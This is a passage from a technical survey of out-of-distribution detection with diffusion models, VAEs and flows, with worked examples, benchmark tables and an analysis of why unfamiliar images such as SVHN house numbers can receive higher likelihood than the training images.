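DDPM-OOD beat the strongest earlier method in the comparison on 13 of 15 pairs of familiar and unfamiliar image sets. Its success depended heavily on using both squared error and LPIPS. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar set and SVHN as the unfamiliar one, the two distances together gave an AUROC of 0.979, while LPIPS alone gave 0.985 and squared error alone gave 0.402, worse than guessing. When the unfamiliar images were CelebA's celebrity faces, LPIPS alone gave only 0.505 and squared error alone gave 0.703. Since LPIPS relies on a separate classifier, part of the success comes from outside the diffusion model.

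Hiding part of the image is another way to corrupt it. *Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection with Diffusion Inpainting* (2023) introduced LMD ("lift, map, detect"), which masks regions of the image, has the diffusion model fill them in and measures the distance between the result and the original. The assumption is again that the model fills gaps in a familiar image correctly and pulls an unfamiliar one towards the familiar data.

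### Why an unfamiliar image can be easier to reconstruct

Javid and colleagues explain the failures of squared error with an exact identity. Let $u$ be a clean image, $x$ its noisy version and $g$ the ideal denoiser for familiar data. Let $h$ be the ideal denoiser for the unfamiliar data, which only the analysis needs. The error of $g$ on an unfamiliar image then splits into two parts:

$$u - g(x) = \big(u - h(x)\big) + \big(h(x) - g(x)\big)$$

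For any given $x$, the first part averages to zero over the unfamiliar images that could have produced $x$, so the cross term disappears after squaring and averaging. Subtracting the average error on familiar images gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{unf}}\lVert u-g\rVert^2 - \mathbb{E}_{\text{fam}}\lVert u-g\rVert^2 = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\text{unf}}\lVert u-h\rVert^2 - \mathbb{E}_{\text{fam}}\lVert u-g\rVert^2}_{\text{difference in difficulty}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\text{unf}}\lVert h-g\rVert^2}_{\text{mismatch}}$$

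The difference in difficulty compares the errors of two ideal denoisers, each on its own kind of data, and it is negative if the unfamiliar images are easier to denoise. The mismatch is a squared distance, so it cannot be negative. By the denoiser formula, it equals $\sigma^4$ times the average squared difference between the two score functions. Unfamiliar images have the lower average error whenever the difference in difficulty is negative and larger in magnitude than the mismatch.

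A Gaussian example shows how easily this happens. Suppose the familiar data have mean 0 and variance 1 and the noise has variance 0.25, so that $g(x) = 0.8x$ as before. Suppose the unfamiliar data have the same mean but a variance of 0.25, so that $h(x) = 0.5x$. The average squared error of each ideal denoiser on its own data is 0.2 for the familiar data and 0.125 for the unfamiliar data, a difference in difficulty of $-0.075$. The mismatch is $0.3^2 \times 0.5 = 0.045$. These add up to $-0.03$, so $g$ has a lower average error on the unfamiliar data (0.17) than on the data it was designed for (0.20).

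Javid and colleagues estimated both terms on real images using a second denoiser trained on SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs. With either CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 (similar photographs in 100 classes) as the familiar set, the house numbers were much easier to denoise, and the mismatch offset only 18% to 51% of that advantage. Squared error alone therefore gave the familiar image the higher error in most pairs of one familiar image and one house number, with an AUROC of 0.148 for CIFAR-10 and 0.122 for CIFAR-100.

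### Two sheets and the plane between them

The same paper gives an example in which the familiar data lie on two parallel sheets and the unfamiliar data lie on the plane midway between them. Only the position across the gap distinguishes familiar from unfamiliar data, so the example can be reduced to one dimension, with the familiar data in the earlier clusters at $-3$ and $+3$ and every unfamiliar input at 0.

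Without added noise, the ideal denoiser leaves an input at 0 unchanged, which was the blind spot of the plain denoising autoencoder. Adding light noise first removes the blind spot, because the noise pushes the input to one side and the denoiser then usually moves it to a cluster 3 units from 0, for a squared error close to 9. Heavy noise brings the problem back. It hides which cluster an input came from, so the denoiser's output is close to the average of the two clusters, which is 0. The error is then small for the unfamiliar input at 0 and large for a familiar one.

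The table gives the averages over the noise for this example. The posterior variance measures the spread of the clean inputs that could have produced $x$, assuming the input was familiar.

| Noise standard deviation | 0.5 | 3 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error, familiar (clusters) | 0.00 | 4.05 | 7.16 |
| Squared error, unfamiliar (midpoint) | 7.82 | 3.55 | 1.56 |
| Posterior variance, familiar (clusters) | 0.00 | 4.05 | 7.16 |
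| Posterior variance, unfamiliar (midpoint) | 1.18 | 5.45 | 7.44 |

Which input has the larger squared error changes as the noise grows, but the posterior variance is higher for the unfamiliar input in every column. A noisy version of the midpoint tends to stay near the middle, where it is hardest to tell which cluster it came from. Javid and colleagues prove for the two sheets that the unfamiliar input has the higher variance at every noise level, although the gap approaches zero as the noise grows.

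Removing the noise step by step, as DDPM-OOD does, would not prevent the reversal. Under extreme noise, that procedure returns one of the two clusters roughly at random. The squared error is 9 for an input at the midpoint and either 0 or 36 for an input at a cluster, with an average of 18.

### Posterior covariance: EigenScore

The denoiser itself provides the posterior variance. If one differentiates its output with respect to the noisy input,

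$$\mathrm{Cov}[u\,|\,x] = \sigma^2\, \frac{\partial g}{\partial x}$$

In the Gaussian example, the derivative of $0.8x$ is 0.8, so the posterior variance is $0.25 \times 0.8 = 0.2$, which matches the error above. For images, the derivative is a matrix called the Jacobian, with one entry for every pair of input and output values. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, so its Jacobian has more than nine million entries.

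*EigenScore* (Shoushtari, Wang and colleagues, 2025) avoids computing the whole matrix by estimating only its largest eigenvalues, which give the posterior variances along the directions in which the possible clean images differ most. The method shifts the noisy image slightly forwards and backwards along a direction, takes the difference between the denoiser's two outputs as the next direction, and repeats. To get the detection score, it sums the few largest eigenvalues at each of several noise levels, standardises each sum, and adds the results. In a direct comparison over 12 pairs of datasets, this score had an average AUROC of 0.834, against 0.652 for the denoising error.

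The theory behind EigenScore is weaker than these results. Shoushtari and colleagues argue that a denoiser trained on familiar data has a larger expected error on unfamiliar data, but they prove only that its error there is larger than that of a denoiser trained on the unfamiliar data. In the Gaussian example, the denoiser trained on familiar data has an error of 0.17 on unfamiliar data. This is higher than the 0.125 of a denoiser trained on the unfamiliar data, but lower than its own error of 0.20 on familiar data. The posterior variance does not separate familiar from unfamiliar data in that example either, since it is 0.2 for every input.

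They also derive that every eigenvalue approaches $\sigma^2$ under heavy noise. This cannot be right in general, because the posterior variance of the two clusters never exceeds 9, however large $\sigma$ becomes. Javid and colleagues prove that, for mixtures of Gaussians, the posterior covariance approaches the overall covariance of the familiar data as the noise grows, whatever the input. The practical advice in both papers is that very high noise levels provide little information about the individual image.

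### Path geometry and curvature: DiffPath and SCOPED

DDPM-OOD and EigenScore need a diffusion model trained on the familiar data. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with a Single Unconditional Diffusion Model* (Heng, Thiery and Soh, 2024) introduces DiffPath, which uses one model for every task. A diffusion model defines a deterministic path from any image to pure noise, and DiffPath follows this path in ten steps. The network's noise prediction at each step indicates how fast the image is changing along the path, and the change in that prediction between steps approximates the path's curvature.

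DiffPath sums the first, second and third powers of both quantities, which gives six numbers per image. It then fits a probability density to the numbers from familiar images and treats an input as unfamiliar if its numbers are improbable under that density, whether too high or too low. The odd powers preserve signs, which a simpler version discarded by using only the size of the curvature. That version could not distinguish CIFAR-10 photographs from their negatives (AUROC 0.500), while the six numbers separated them almost perfectly (0.994).

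With a model trained only on CelebA faces, DiffPath had an average AUROC of 0.931 over 12 dataset pairs, after a correction for image resizing, which can inflate such scores. An untrained network scored 0.501, so the model has to learn something about images, though not necessarily about the familiar ones. DiffPath reached only 0.590 with CIFAR-10 as the familiar set and CIFAR-100 as the unfamiliar one.

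Each step along a path has to wait for the one before. Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (2025), in *SCOPED*, instead evaluate the model at one or two separate noise levels and compute

$$T(x) = \frac{\lVert \nabla \log p(x)\rVert^2}{-\,\mathrm{tr}\,\nabla^2 \log p(x)}$$

The numerator is the squared length of the score function, and the denominator is the total downward curvature of the log density. The two have equal averages over familiar data, so a typical familiar input should have a ratio near 1.

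For a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance $s^2$ in each of $d$ coordinates, $T(x) = \lVert x\rVert^2/(d s^2)$. With $d = 3{,}072$, the values of $T(x)$ for random draws have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of about 0.026. At the centre, where the density is highest, $T(x)$ is 0. SCOPED can therefore flag an input whose density is much higher than that of typical draws, which a threshold on low density would miss.

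Real familiar images do not always have ratios near 1, so SCOPED also fits a density to the ratios of familiar images. On image tasks, it does this at two noise levels, one very low and one moderate, and uses the result that more strongly suggests the image is unfamiliar. This takes two passes through the network and two derivative calculations, each requiring about as much computation as a pass. Using the same CelebA model as DiffPath, SCOPED averaged 0.892 over nine dataset pairs, slightly below DiffPath's 0.918. It did worse than guessing (0.477) with CIFAR-10 as the familiar set and CIFAR-100 as the unfamiliar one.

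### Internal sensitivity: DUO

EigenScore measures how the denoiser's output responds to small changes in the noisy image. DUO measures the response of an intermediate layer, because later layers can weaken or cancel a response before it reaches the output, and combines it with the reconstruction error. When CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 was the familiar set and SVHN was the unfamiliar one, the strongest intermediate layers were more sensitive to the unfamiliar images, but the output was about equally sensitive to both sets or more sensitive to the familiar images.

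A feature's sensitivity to its input can also separate familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones when its value cannot. In an example from Javid and colleagues, familiar inputs lie between 0 and 1 and unfamiliar ones between 2 and 2.5. Suppose a feature equals $x$ on the familiar range and $2(x-2)$ on the unfamiliar range. Its values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 in both cases, but its slope is 1 for every familiar input and 2 for every unfamiliar one.

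To measure sensitivity in an image network, DUO nudges the noisy image forwards and backwards in 32 random directions and records how the chosen layer changes. It sums the three largest eigenvalues of these responses and combines the results from three noise levels. The reconstruction error comes from denoising in a single step at several levels. After standardising both on a calibration set of 500 familiar images, DUO computes

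$$S = \gamma\, z_{\text{reconstruction}} + (1-\gamma)\, z_{\text{sensitivity}}$$

DUO can choose all its settings without unfamiliar data. It rotates the calibration images or turns them upside down, and selects the layer whose sensitivity best separates these copies from the originals. The same copies help to set $\gamma$, which ranged from 0.206 for CIFAR-10 to 0.507 for CelebA. DUO selects the noise levels at which sensitivity varies least across familiar images, relative to its average. The rotated copies are only a stand-in for real unfamiliar inputs, and probably a poor one for microscope images, which often look much the same in any orientation.

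### Accuracy and cost

The main benchmark by Javid and colleagues uses CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN and CelebA. Each dataset serves as the familiar set against each of the other three, which makes 12 pairs. They measured the time per image on one A100 graphics processor, processing one image at a time.

| Method | Average AUROC, 12 pairs | CIFAR-10 familiar, SVHN unfamiliar | CIFAR-100 familiar, CIFAR-10 unfamiliar | Seconds per image |
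|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMD | 0.771 | 0.821 | 0.569 | 190.85 |
| DDPM-OOD | 0.817 | 0.944 | 0.462 | 3.62 |
| EigenScore | 0.838 | 0.810 | 0.642 | 9.48 |
| DiffPath | 0.784 | 0.729 | 0.475 | 0.29 |
| SCOPED | 0.756 | 0.658 | 0.446 | not reported |
| DUO | 0.897 | 0.986 | 0.657 | 0.28 |

DUO had the highest average, and both of its signals contributed. Sensitivity alone averaged 0.856 and reconstruction error alone averaged 0.704. DUO's advantage was greater on larger images. With a model of human faces at 256 by 256 pixels, DUO averaged 0.999 against animal faces and microscope images, compared with 0.826 for the next best method.

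Similar datasets remain hard to tell apart. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar set, DUO's AUROC for CIFAR-10 is only 0.657. Each test used 500 familiar and 500 unfamiliar images, so the standard error of this AUROC is about 0.017, and DUO's lead over EigenScore on this pair could easily be chance. Swapping the two datasets makes the task much easier, with an AUROC of 0.876, probably because a model trained on CIFAR-100's varied classes has already learned much of what CIFAR-10 contains.

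DUO's worst result is 0.544, with CIFAR-100 as the familiar dataset and CelebA as the unfamiliar one. Reconstruction error alone scores 0.697 on this pair, so the combination made detection worse. When Javid and colleagues used examples from one unfamiliar dataset to choose the layer and noise levels, the average over all pairs rose from 0.897 to 0.920, so choosing these settings without such examples lowers accuracy somewhat.

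DUO was also applied to diffusion models that plan movements for simulated robots. It detected random behaviour almost perfectly, with AUROCs of at least 0.997. Its scores were close to chance (0.513 to 0.579) when the familiar data were a half-trained agent's whole training history and the unfamiliar data came from that agent's final behaviour, some of which is already in that history.

The averages in the table are less reliable than their three decimal places suggest, because the same method can score very differently when different researchers test it. For DDPM-OOD with CIFAR-10 as the familiar set and SVHN as the unfamiliar one, Graham and colleagues reported 0.979, but the reimplementation by Heng and colleagues got 0.390, close to the 0.402 that squared error alone had given in the original paper. With SVHN as the familiar set and CelebA as the unfamiliar one, DiffPath scored 0.979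 in its own paper and 0.328 in DUO's benchmark. Shoushtari and colleagues reported an average of 0.869 for EigenScore on the same 12 pairs after tuning some settings on validation data. With fixed settings, their average was 0.834, close to the 0.838 in the table. DUO's average lead over EigenScore is therefore 0.059 using the table's figure, or 0.028 using the tuned one.

The differences in speed are much larger. At 191 seconds per image, LMD would need about 53 hours for 1,000 images, while DUO would need less than five minutes. LMD runs the network 10,000 times per image, EigenScore 7,000 times and DUO 197 times. DiffPath needs only ten runs but takes about as long as DUO, because DUO can do many of its runs in parallel. The fastest method in the benchmark was GEPC, which checks whether the denoiser behaves consistently when the image is transformed. It took 0.15 seconds and had an average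 AUROC of 0.784. Graham and colleagues considered DDPM-OOD suitable for medical imaging, where a warning within minutes may be acceptable, but less so for self-driving cars. These times exclude training the diffusion model. DUO needs a model trained on the familiar data, which may be impractical if such data are scarce.

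## Variational autoencoders and why high likelihood can mislead

A VAE gives several detection scores from one pass through its encoder and decoder, so it needs far less computation per input than most diffusion methods. Of these scores, the likelihood, or the ELBO as a stand-in for it, has the clearest justification, because a model of the inputs should give unfamiliar inputs a low density. With images, however, the ranking is sometimes almost completely reversed, and unfamiliar images get higher likelihoods than familiar ones.

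### One input through a VAE

A VAE can be worked out by hand if its latent code $z$ is a single number drawn from a standard Gaussian and its decoder turns $z$ into a pair of numbers with mean $(3z, 0)$ and Gaussian noise of variance 1 in each coordinate. Familiar inputs therefore lie near the horizontal axis, with a standard deviation of about 3.2 along it and 1 across it. For an input $(x_1, x_2)$, the ideal encoder returns a Gaussian over codes with mean $0.3x_1$ and variance 0.1.

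For the input (3, 1), the mean code is 0.9, which the decoder maps to (2.7, 0). The squared reconstruction error is $0.3^2 + 1^2 = 1.09$. The negative ELBO is the sum of a reconstruction term and the KL term, which measures how unusual the code is. The table compares this input with two unfamiliar ones.

| Input | Squared reconstruction error | KL term | Negative ELBO |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1), familiar | 1.09 | 1.11 | 3.94 |
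| (0, 4), off the axis | 16.00 | 0.70 | 10.99 |
| (10, 0), far along the axis | 1.00 | 5.20 | 7.99 |

The reconstruction error misses (10, 0) because the decoder can produce points anywhere along the axis. The KL term misses (0, 4) because its mean code is 0, the most probable code under the prior. The negative ELBO includes both terms and is higher for both unfamiliar inputs than for the familiar one.

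An and Cho (2015), in *Variational Autoencoder based Anomaly Detection using Reconstruction Probability*, proposed a score that accounts for the decoder's uncertainty. Their decoder outputs a mean and a variance for each coordinate. To score an input, they draw several codes from the encoder's distribution, compute the density that the decoder gives the input under each code, and average the results. A low average indicates an anomaly. Plain reconstruction error treats a miss of 0.2 on a pixel the same whatever the decoder's standard deviation, whereas the log density falls by 0.08 nats (units of the natural logarithm) if the standard deviation is 0.5 and by 8 nats if it is 0.05.

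An and Cho also argue that thresholds are easier to choose for this score because a 1% probability means the same thing for any data. That does not hold for continuous inputs, because the decoder then outputs densities, which can exceed 1 and depend on the units of measurement.

They tested the score on MNIST by leaving one digit out of the training data and treating it as the anomaly. The VAE had a higher AUROC than a denoising autoencoder for nine of the ten digits, with averages of 0.731 and 0.685. But when the anomaly was the digit 1, the VAE's AUROC was 0.136. An and Cho attribute this to the 1 being a single vertical stroke, which the VAE had learned to reproduce by training on digits such as 4, 7 and 9.

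The KL term can also serve as a score by itself. *The Conditional Entropy Bottleneck* tested a closely related quantity, the rate, in classifiers that compress each input into a random code. The rate could detect unfamiliar images much better than the entropy of the classifier's output, but one of the models detected them poorly even with the rate.

### A tighter bound on the likelihood

In the small example, the ELBO equals the log likelihood because the encoder is ideal. If the encoder wrongly gave (3, 1) a mean code of 0 instead of 0.9, the negative ELBO would rise by 4.05 to 7.99, and this familiar input would look as unfamiliar as (10, 0).

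Burda, Grosse and Salakhutdinov (2015), in *Importance Weighted Autoencoders*, reduce this error by drawing $k$ codes and averaging before taking the logarithm:

$$\mathcal{L}_k(x) = \mathbb{E}_{z_1,\dots,z_k \sim q(z|x)}\left[\log \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{p(x, z_i)}{q(z_i|x)}\right]$$

With $k=1$ this is the ordinary ELBO. Dividing by $q(z_i|x)$ corrects for how often the encoder samples each code, so a few good codes can make up for many bad ones. Burda and colleagues proved that increasing $k$ never loosens the bound, and that $\mathcal{L}_k$ approaches $\log p(x)$ as $k$ grows if the ratio inside the sum is bounded.

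A tighter bound does not necessarily improve detection. The encoder probably makes its largest errors on unfamiliar inputs, and those errors raise the detection score, so removing them may discard some useful evidence. The likelihood also depends on modelling choices. *Likelihood Assignment for Out-of-Distribution Inputs in Deep Generative Models* (2019) cites a finding by Bütepage and colleagues that a VAE's likelihood for unfamiliar inputs varies with the assumed distribution of pixel values and the method used to evaluate the likelihood.

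### Distance in latent space

Another approach ignores the density of the input and asks how far its code lies from the codes of familiar inputs. Mundt, Pliushch and colleagues (2019), in *Open Set Recognition Through Deep Neural Network Uncertainty*, did this for networks that classify an input from its latent code. For each class, they averaged the codes of the correctly classified training examples and measured each code's distance from that average. They then fitted a Weibull distribution, a standard model for extreme values, to the largest 5% of the distances. For a new input whose code lies at distance $d$ from a class average, the fit gives an outlier probability:

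$$\omega(d) = 1 - \exp\!\left(-\left(\frac{d-\tau}{\lambda}\right)^{\kappa}\right)$$

where $\tau$, $\lambda$ and $\kappa$ are the fitted shift, scale and shape. Fitting only the largest distances makes sense because the decision concerns codes at the edge of a class.

They compared this score with the entropy of the classifier's output, and trained the network both with and without a decoder that reconstructs the input. The table shows the share of unfamiliar images that networks trained on Fashion-MNIST rejected when the threshold was set to accept 95% of familiar images.

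| Unfamiliar images | Entropy, with decoder | Latent distance, no decoder | Latent distance, with decoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 54.6% | 67.4% | 91.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 48.7% | 47.1% | 93.0% |
| SVHN | 38.9% | 32.1% | 88.8% |

The decoder helped a lot here, presumably because reconstruction requires the code to keep information that classification alone would discard. It did not help in networks trained on MNIST, where latent distance rejected 99.9% of clothing images without the decoder and 96.6% with it. The method also needs class labels, which a plain VAE does not use.

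*Enclosing Prototypical Variational Autoencoder for Explainable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Orglmeister, Bochinski and colleagues, 2025) made the distances part of training. Its model, ProtoDistVAE, learns a point in latent space, called a prototype, for each class and classifies an input by the distance $d$ from its code to each prototype. The logit for a class is $-(d/2)^2$, which is nearly flat close to the prototype, so codes can spread out around it instead of collapsing onto it and can keep the detail the decoder needs. The detector computes a relative distance and a reconstruction error measured with LPIPS, puts both on a common scale using held-out familiar data, and combines them so that a high value of either can flag the input as unfamiliar.

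With MNIST as the familiar dataset, this gave an AUROC of 0.999 on near unfamiliar images and 1.000 on far ones. With CIFAR-100, it gave only 0.653 and 0.742, compared with 0.827 and 0.807 for a deep ensemble. The model also classified only 48.8% of familiar images correctly, compared with 80.5% for the ensemble. On pictures from a camera on a commuter train, where the task was to tell people and trains from false detections, the best version reached 0.888. Orglmeister and colleagues attribute this good result to the low variety of the pictures, which show people and trains from similar angles.

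### How large the latent code should be

The size of the code limits what the decoder can reconstruct. In the small example, a single number cannot describe an input's position across the axis, so the decoder reconstructs (0, 4) as (0, 0). A second code number with the same effect across the axis would change the reconstruction to (0, 3.6) and reduce the squared error from 16 to 0.16. With no code, the decoder would always return (0, 0), and even the familiar input (3, 1) would have a squared error of 10. An ordinary autoencoder has the same trade-off.

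Orglmeister and colleagues tested a score based only on latent distance, using codes 1/3, 1/24 and 1/96 the size of the input. For a 32-by-32 colour image, these codes contain 1,024, 128 and 32 numbers. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar dataset, the AUROC for near images stayed between 0.754 and 0.763. With ImageNet as the familiar dataset, the AUROC for far images was 0.707, 0.786 and 0.501, from the largest code to the smallest, so the detector did no better than chance with the smallest code.

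A VAE may use fewer code dimensions than it is given, because the KL term penalizes the information that the code carries. Burda and colleagues found that VAEs can learn overly simple representations that leave part of the network's capacity unused. The right code size also depends on which unfamiliar inputs will arrive. For example, a code large enough to draw a 4, a 7 and a 9 is probably large enough to draw an unfamiliar 1.

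### The house numbers that scored higher than photographs

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, found a failure like that of the digit 1 in the likelihoods of several kinds of model. Most of their experiments used Glow, a flow-based model. A flow maps an input $x$ to a latent code $z = f(x)$ of the same size through invertible steps, which makes the exact likelihood easy to compute:

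$$\log p(x) = \log p(z) + \log\left|\det \frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\right|$$

The second term accounts for how much $f$ stretches or compresses the space around $x$. Because the likelihoods are exact, error in the ELBO cannot be the explanation.

They trained one Glow model on CIFAR-10's photographs of animals and vehicles and another on Fashion-MNIST's images of clothing. They then measured the likelihood each model assigned to new images from its own dataset and to images from a dataset it was not trained on. The results below are in bits per dimension, which is $-\log_2 p(x)$ divided by the number of pixel values, so a lower number means a higher likelihood.

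| Average bits per dimension | Trained on CIFAR-10 | Trained on Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Training images | 3.386 | 2.902 |
| New familiar images | 3.464 | 2.958 |
| Unfamiliar images | 2.389 (SVHN) | 1.833 (MNIST) |

The CIFAR-10 model gave images of house numbers a higher likelihood than the photographs it was trained on. The gap between new photographs and house numbers was 1.075 bits per dimension. Each image has 3,072 pixel values, so this amounts to about 3,300 bits, or 2,290 nats, per image. Histograms showed that the whole distribution for house numbers had shifted, so the difference was not caused by a few outliers.

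The reversal also appeared in a VAE and in PixelCNN, a model that predicts an image pixel by pixel. It lasted throughout training, and averaging the likelihoods of five separately trained Glows left it almost unchanged. Images of a single colour received the highest likelihood, at 0.589 bits per dimension. House numbers still scored higher in a version of Glow where the stretching term was the same for every input, although that term had at first appeared to be responsible for the reversal.

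The failure depends on which dataset the model learned from. Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024), in *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox*, measured how well low likelihood identifies unfamiliar images for a flow and a diffusion model:

| Familiar dataset | Unfamiliar dataset | AUROC, flow | AUROC, diffusion model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.063 | 0.064 |
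| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.391 | 0.360 |
| Fashion-MNIST | MNIST | 0.073 | 0.240 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.987 | 0.996 |
| MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | 1.000 | 0.996 |

Likelihood separates familiar from unfamiliar images almost perfectly when the familiar ones are simpler. The problem is also rarer in tabular data than in images. But a user who knows only the familiar data cannot tell in advance whether likelihood will work.

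It is also puzzling that these models do not generate the images they give such high likelihoods. A Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 produces pictures resembling CIFAR-10, never house numbers. Researchers have proposed several explanations, most of them compatible with one another. They mainly disagree about whether a perfect model would make the same mistake.

### Simple inputs get high density

Nalisnick and colleagues explained the gap by the lower variance of the house numbers. They expanded the log density around an average image $x_0$ that the two datasets roughly share:

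$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{unf}}[\log p(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{fam}}[\log p(x)] \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{tr}\!\left[\nabla^2 \log p(x_0)\,(\Sigma_{\text{unf}} - \Sigma_{\text{fam}})\right]$$

Here $\Sigma$ is the covariance of each dataset. If the log density curves downwards in every direction, a dataset with less variation around the same mean gets a higher average likelihood. For a standard Gaussian model and unfamiliar data with a variance of 0.25, the gain is 0.375 nats per coordinate, or 1,152 nats over 3,072 coordinates. SVHN has a similar mean to CIFAR-10 and a lower variance in all three colour channels.

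If this explanation is right, reducing an image's contrast should raise its likelihood. Nalisnick and colleagues moved pixel values towards middle grey, and the likelihood rose for both CIFAR-10 and SVHN. A model trained on ImageNet, which has the highest variance of these datasets, should also give higher likelihoods to CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN than to ImageNet images, and it does. But the expansion is a crude approximation, and their detailed calculation covers only flows with a constant stretching term.

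Kim and Yoon (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, use an exact identity from earlier work by Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem. For familiar data $P$, unfamiliar data $Q$ and a model $P_\theta$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{P}[\log p_\theta] - \mathbb{E}_{Q}[\log p_\theta] = \mathrm{KL}(Q\Vert P_\theta) - \mathrm{KL}(P\Vert P_\theta) + H(Q) - H(P)$$

where $H$ is entropy. Detection needs the left-hand side to be positive. In the Gaussian example the model is perfect, so $\mathrm{KL}(P\Vert P_\theta)$ is zero. The divergence of the unfamiliar data from the model contributes 0.318 nats per coordinate, but its lower entropy subtracts 0.693, which leaves $-0.375$.

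To test the role of entropy, Kim and Yoon added Gaussian noise to the SVHN images and left the familiar images unchanged. The AUROC of flows trained on CIFAR-10 and on CelebA rose from a low value to nearly 1 once the noise reached a standard deviation of about 0.01. Such slight noise adds no information about what an image shows, so the result is strong evidence that simplicity raises the likelihood.

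The identity holds for good and bad models alike, so it does not show whether the model is at fault. If house numbers could never occur in the distribution behind CIFAR-10, a perfect model would give them zero density, and $\mathrm{KL}(Q\Vert P_\theta)$ would be infinite. The identity does not explain why this term is instead small enough for the entropy difference to outweigh it.

### Density is not probability mass

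The probability of a region is its density multiplied by its volume, and in high dimensions the volume can matter more. Take a standard Gaussian in 3,072 dimensions, one for each value in a CIFAR-10 image. At distance $r$ from the centre,

$$\log p(x) = -\frac{3072}{2}\log 2\pi - \frac{r^2}{2}$$

The squared distance of a random sample from the centre is the sum of the squares of 3,072 standard Gaussian numbers. Each square averages 1, so a typical sample lies at a radius of about $\sqrt{3072} \approx 55$. Its log density is $3072/2 = 1{,}536$ nats below that of the centre. But in practice samples never fall near the centre, because the radius has a standard deviation of only about 0.7. Fewer than one sample in a trillion has a radius below 50.

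This is because the volume of a thin shell at radius $r$ is proportional to $r^{3071}$. Halving the radius from 55.4 raises the density by a factor of about $e^{1152}$ but shrinks the shell's volume by a factor of about $e^{2129}$, so the inner shell contains about $e^{977}$ times less probability than the outer one. If this Gaussian described images, with middle grey at the centre, a plain grey image would have the highest density, but the model would almost never generate it.

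Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, attribute the reversal to this mismatch. Familiar inputs should lie in the model's typical set, where the log density is close to its average, and not necessarily where the density is highest. A typicality test therefore flags unusually high likelihoods as well as unusually low ones. It detected the unfamiliar images in several of the difficult cases. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2020), in *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models*, derive a different test from the same mismatch.

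Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, object that the typical set is an arbitrary choice. If a coin lands heads 75% of the time, the most probable long sequence of flips is all heads, but it is outside the typical set, whose members contain about 75% heads. Replacing one typical sequence with the all-heads sequence gives a set of the same size with slightly more total probability. This is correct, but it doesn't account for which alternatives to this coin are plausible. A stuck coin produces all heads, while few mechanisms would produce one particular mixed sequence every time.

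Their second objection is that, under this explanation, images of house numbers are possible draws from the CIFAR-10 distribution, so no detector can separate the two perfectly. This is also true, but it doesn't weaken the explanation much, because the unavoidable error can be tiny. In the Gaussian example, a test based on radius separates points near the centre from ordinary samples almost without error.

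As the Gaussian example shows, a region can have high density but negligible probability, but this does not explain why a trained model gives high density to images of house numbers in particular.

### Low-level pixel statistics

*Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data* attributes the failure to flows learning local correlations between pixels and general ways of transforming images, which are not specific to the training dataset. Neighbouring pixels tend to have similar values in both photographs and pictures of house numbers. If the model has mainly learned to predict a pixel from its neighbours, it will do even better on a smooth image of a house number than on an image of a furry animal.

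Some of the evidence comes from changing the models themselves, which is more convincing than a correlation across datasets. In the same paper, altering the architecture steered flows towards the semantic structure of the images and improved detection. Zhang and colleagues cite a similar experiment in which Schirrmeister and colleagues replaced Glow's convolutional layers, which process small neighbourhoods of pixels, with fully connected ones. Detection improved on the difficult dataset pairs even though the likelihoods worsened, so a better fit to the familiar images can come with worse detection. These experiments used flows, so it is less certain that VAEs fail for the same reason, although An and Cho's vertical strokes suggest something similar.

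### Errors in the model

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the model is wrong. They find it reasonable to assume that the CIFAR-10 distribution would never produce a house number. Under that assumption, a perfect model would give every house number zero density, and likelihood would detect them perfectly.

An error this serious can have almost no effect on the training loss. Suppose a model assigns 99.99% of its probability to a million familiar images and 0.01% to 100 unfamiliar ones, divided equally within each group. Each unfamiliar image then has a probability of $10^{-6}$, slightly more than each familiar image. The model still generates familiar images 99.99% of the time, and its average negative log likelihood on them is 13.8156, compared with 13.8155 if it assigned them all of the probability.

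The difference in the real experiments was about 2,290 nats, but in 3,072 dimensions this could also come from a tiny error in probability. A region 2.2 times narrower than another in every direction has $e^{2422}$ times less volume. Even if its density were $e^{2290}$ times higher, the narrower region would contain $e^{132}$ times less probability, and the model would practically never generate a sample there.

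Maximum-likelihood training does little to prevent such errors. It penalises a model heavily for assigning too little density to familiar inputs, but hardly at all for assigning too much to a small region that contains no data. Zhang and colleagues trained a version of PixelCNN with an added penalty on the density it assigned to unfamiliar images. The likelihood of familiar images stayed high, so the network was capable of a better solution than ordinary training had found.

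A poorly chosen model can have the same effect in one dimension. *Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection with Batch Normalization* (2019) describes a fitted model whose density is highest at a highly atypical point. For example, a single Gaussian fitted to the two clusters at $-3$ and $+3$ peaks at the midpoint, where there is no data.

Kamkari and colleagues reject poor fit as the explanation because their models gave unfamiliar images higher likelihoods than images the models had generated. This does not refute Zhang and colleagues, because in the example with a million images, nearly everything the model generates is also less probable than each of the 100 unfamiliar images. Both groups agree that the affected regions contain little probability. Their disagreement is partly over whether to call a model poor when it is accurate almost everywhere but wrong in the regions that matter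 for detection.

### The choice of coordinates

Perfect density estimation would still not guarantee detection, as Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, showed. A density depends on how one describes the input. If an invertible function $f$ gives a new description, then

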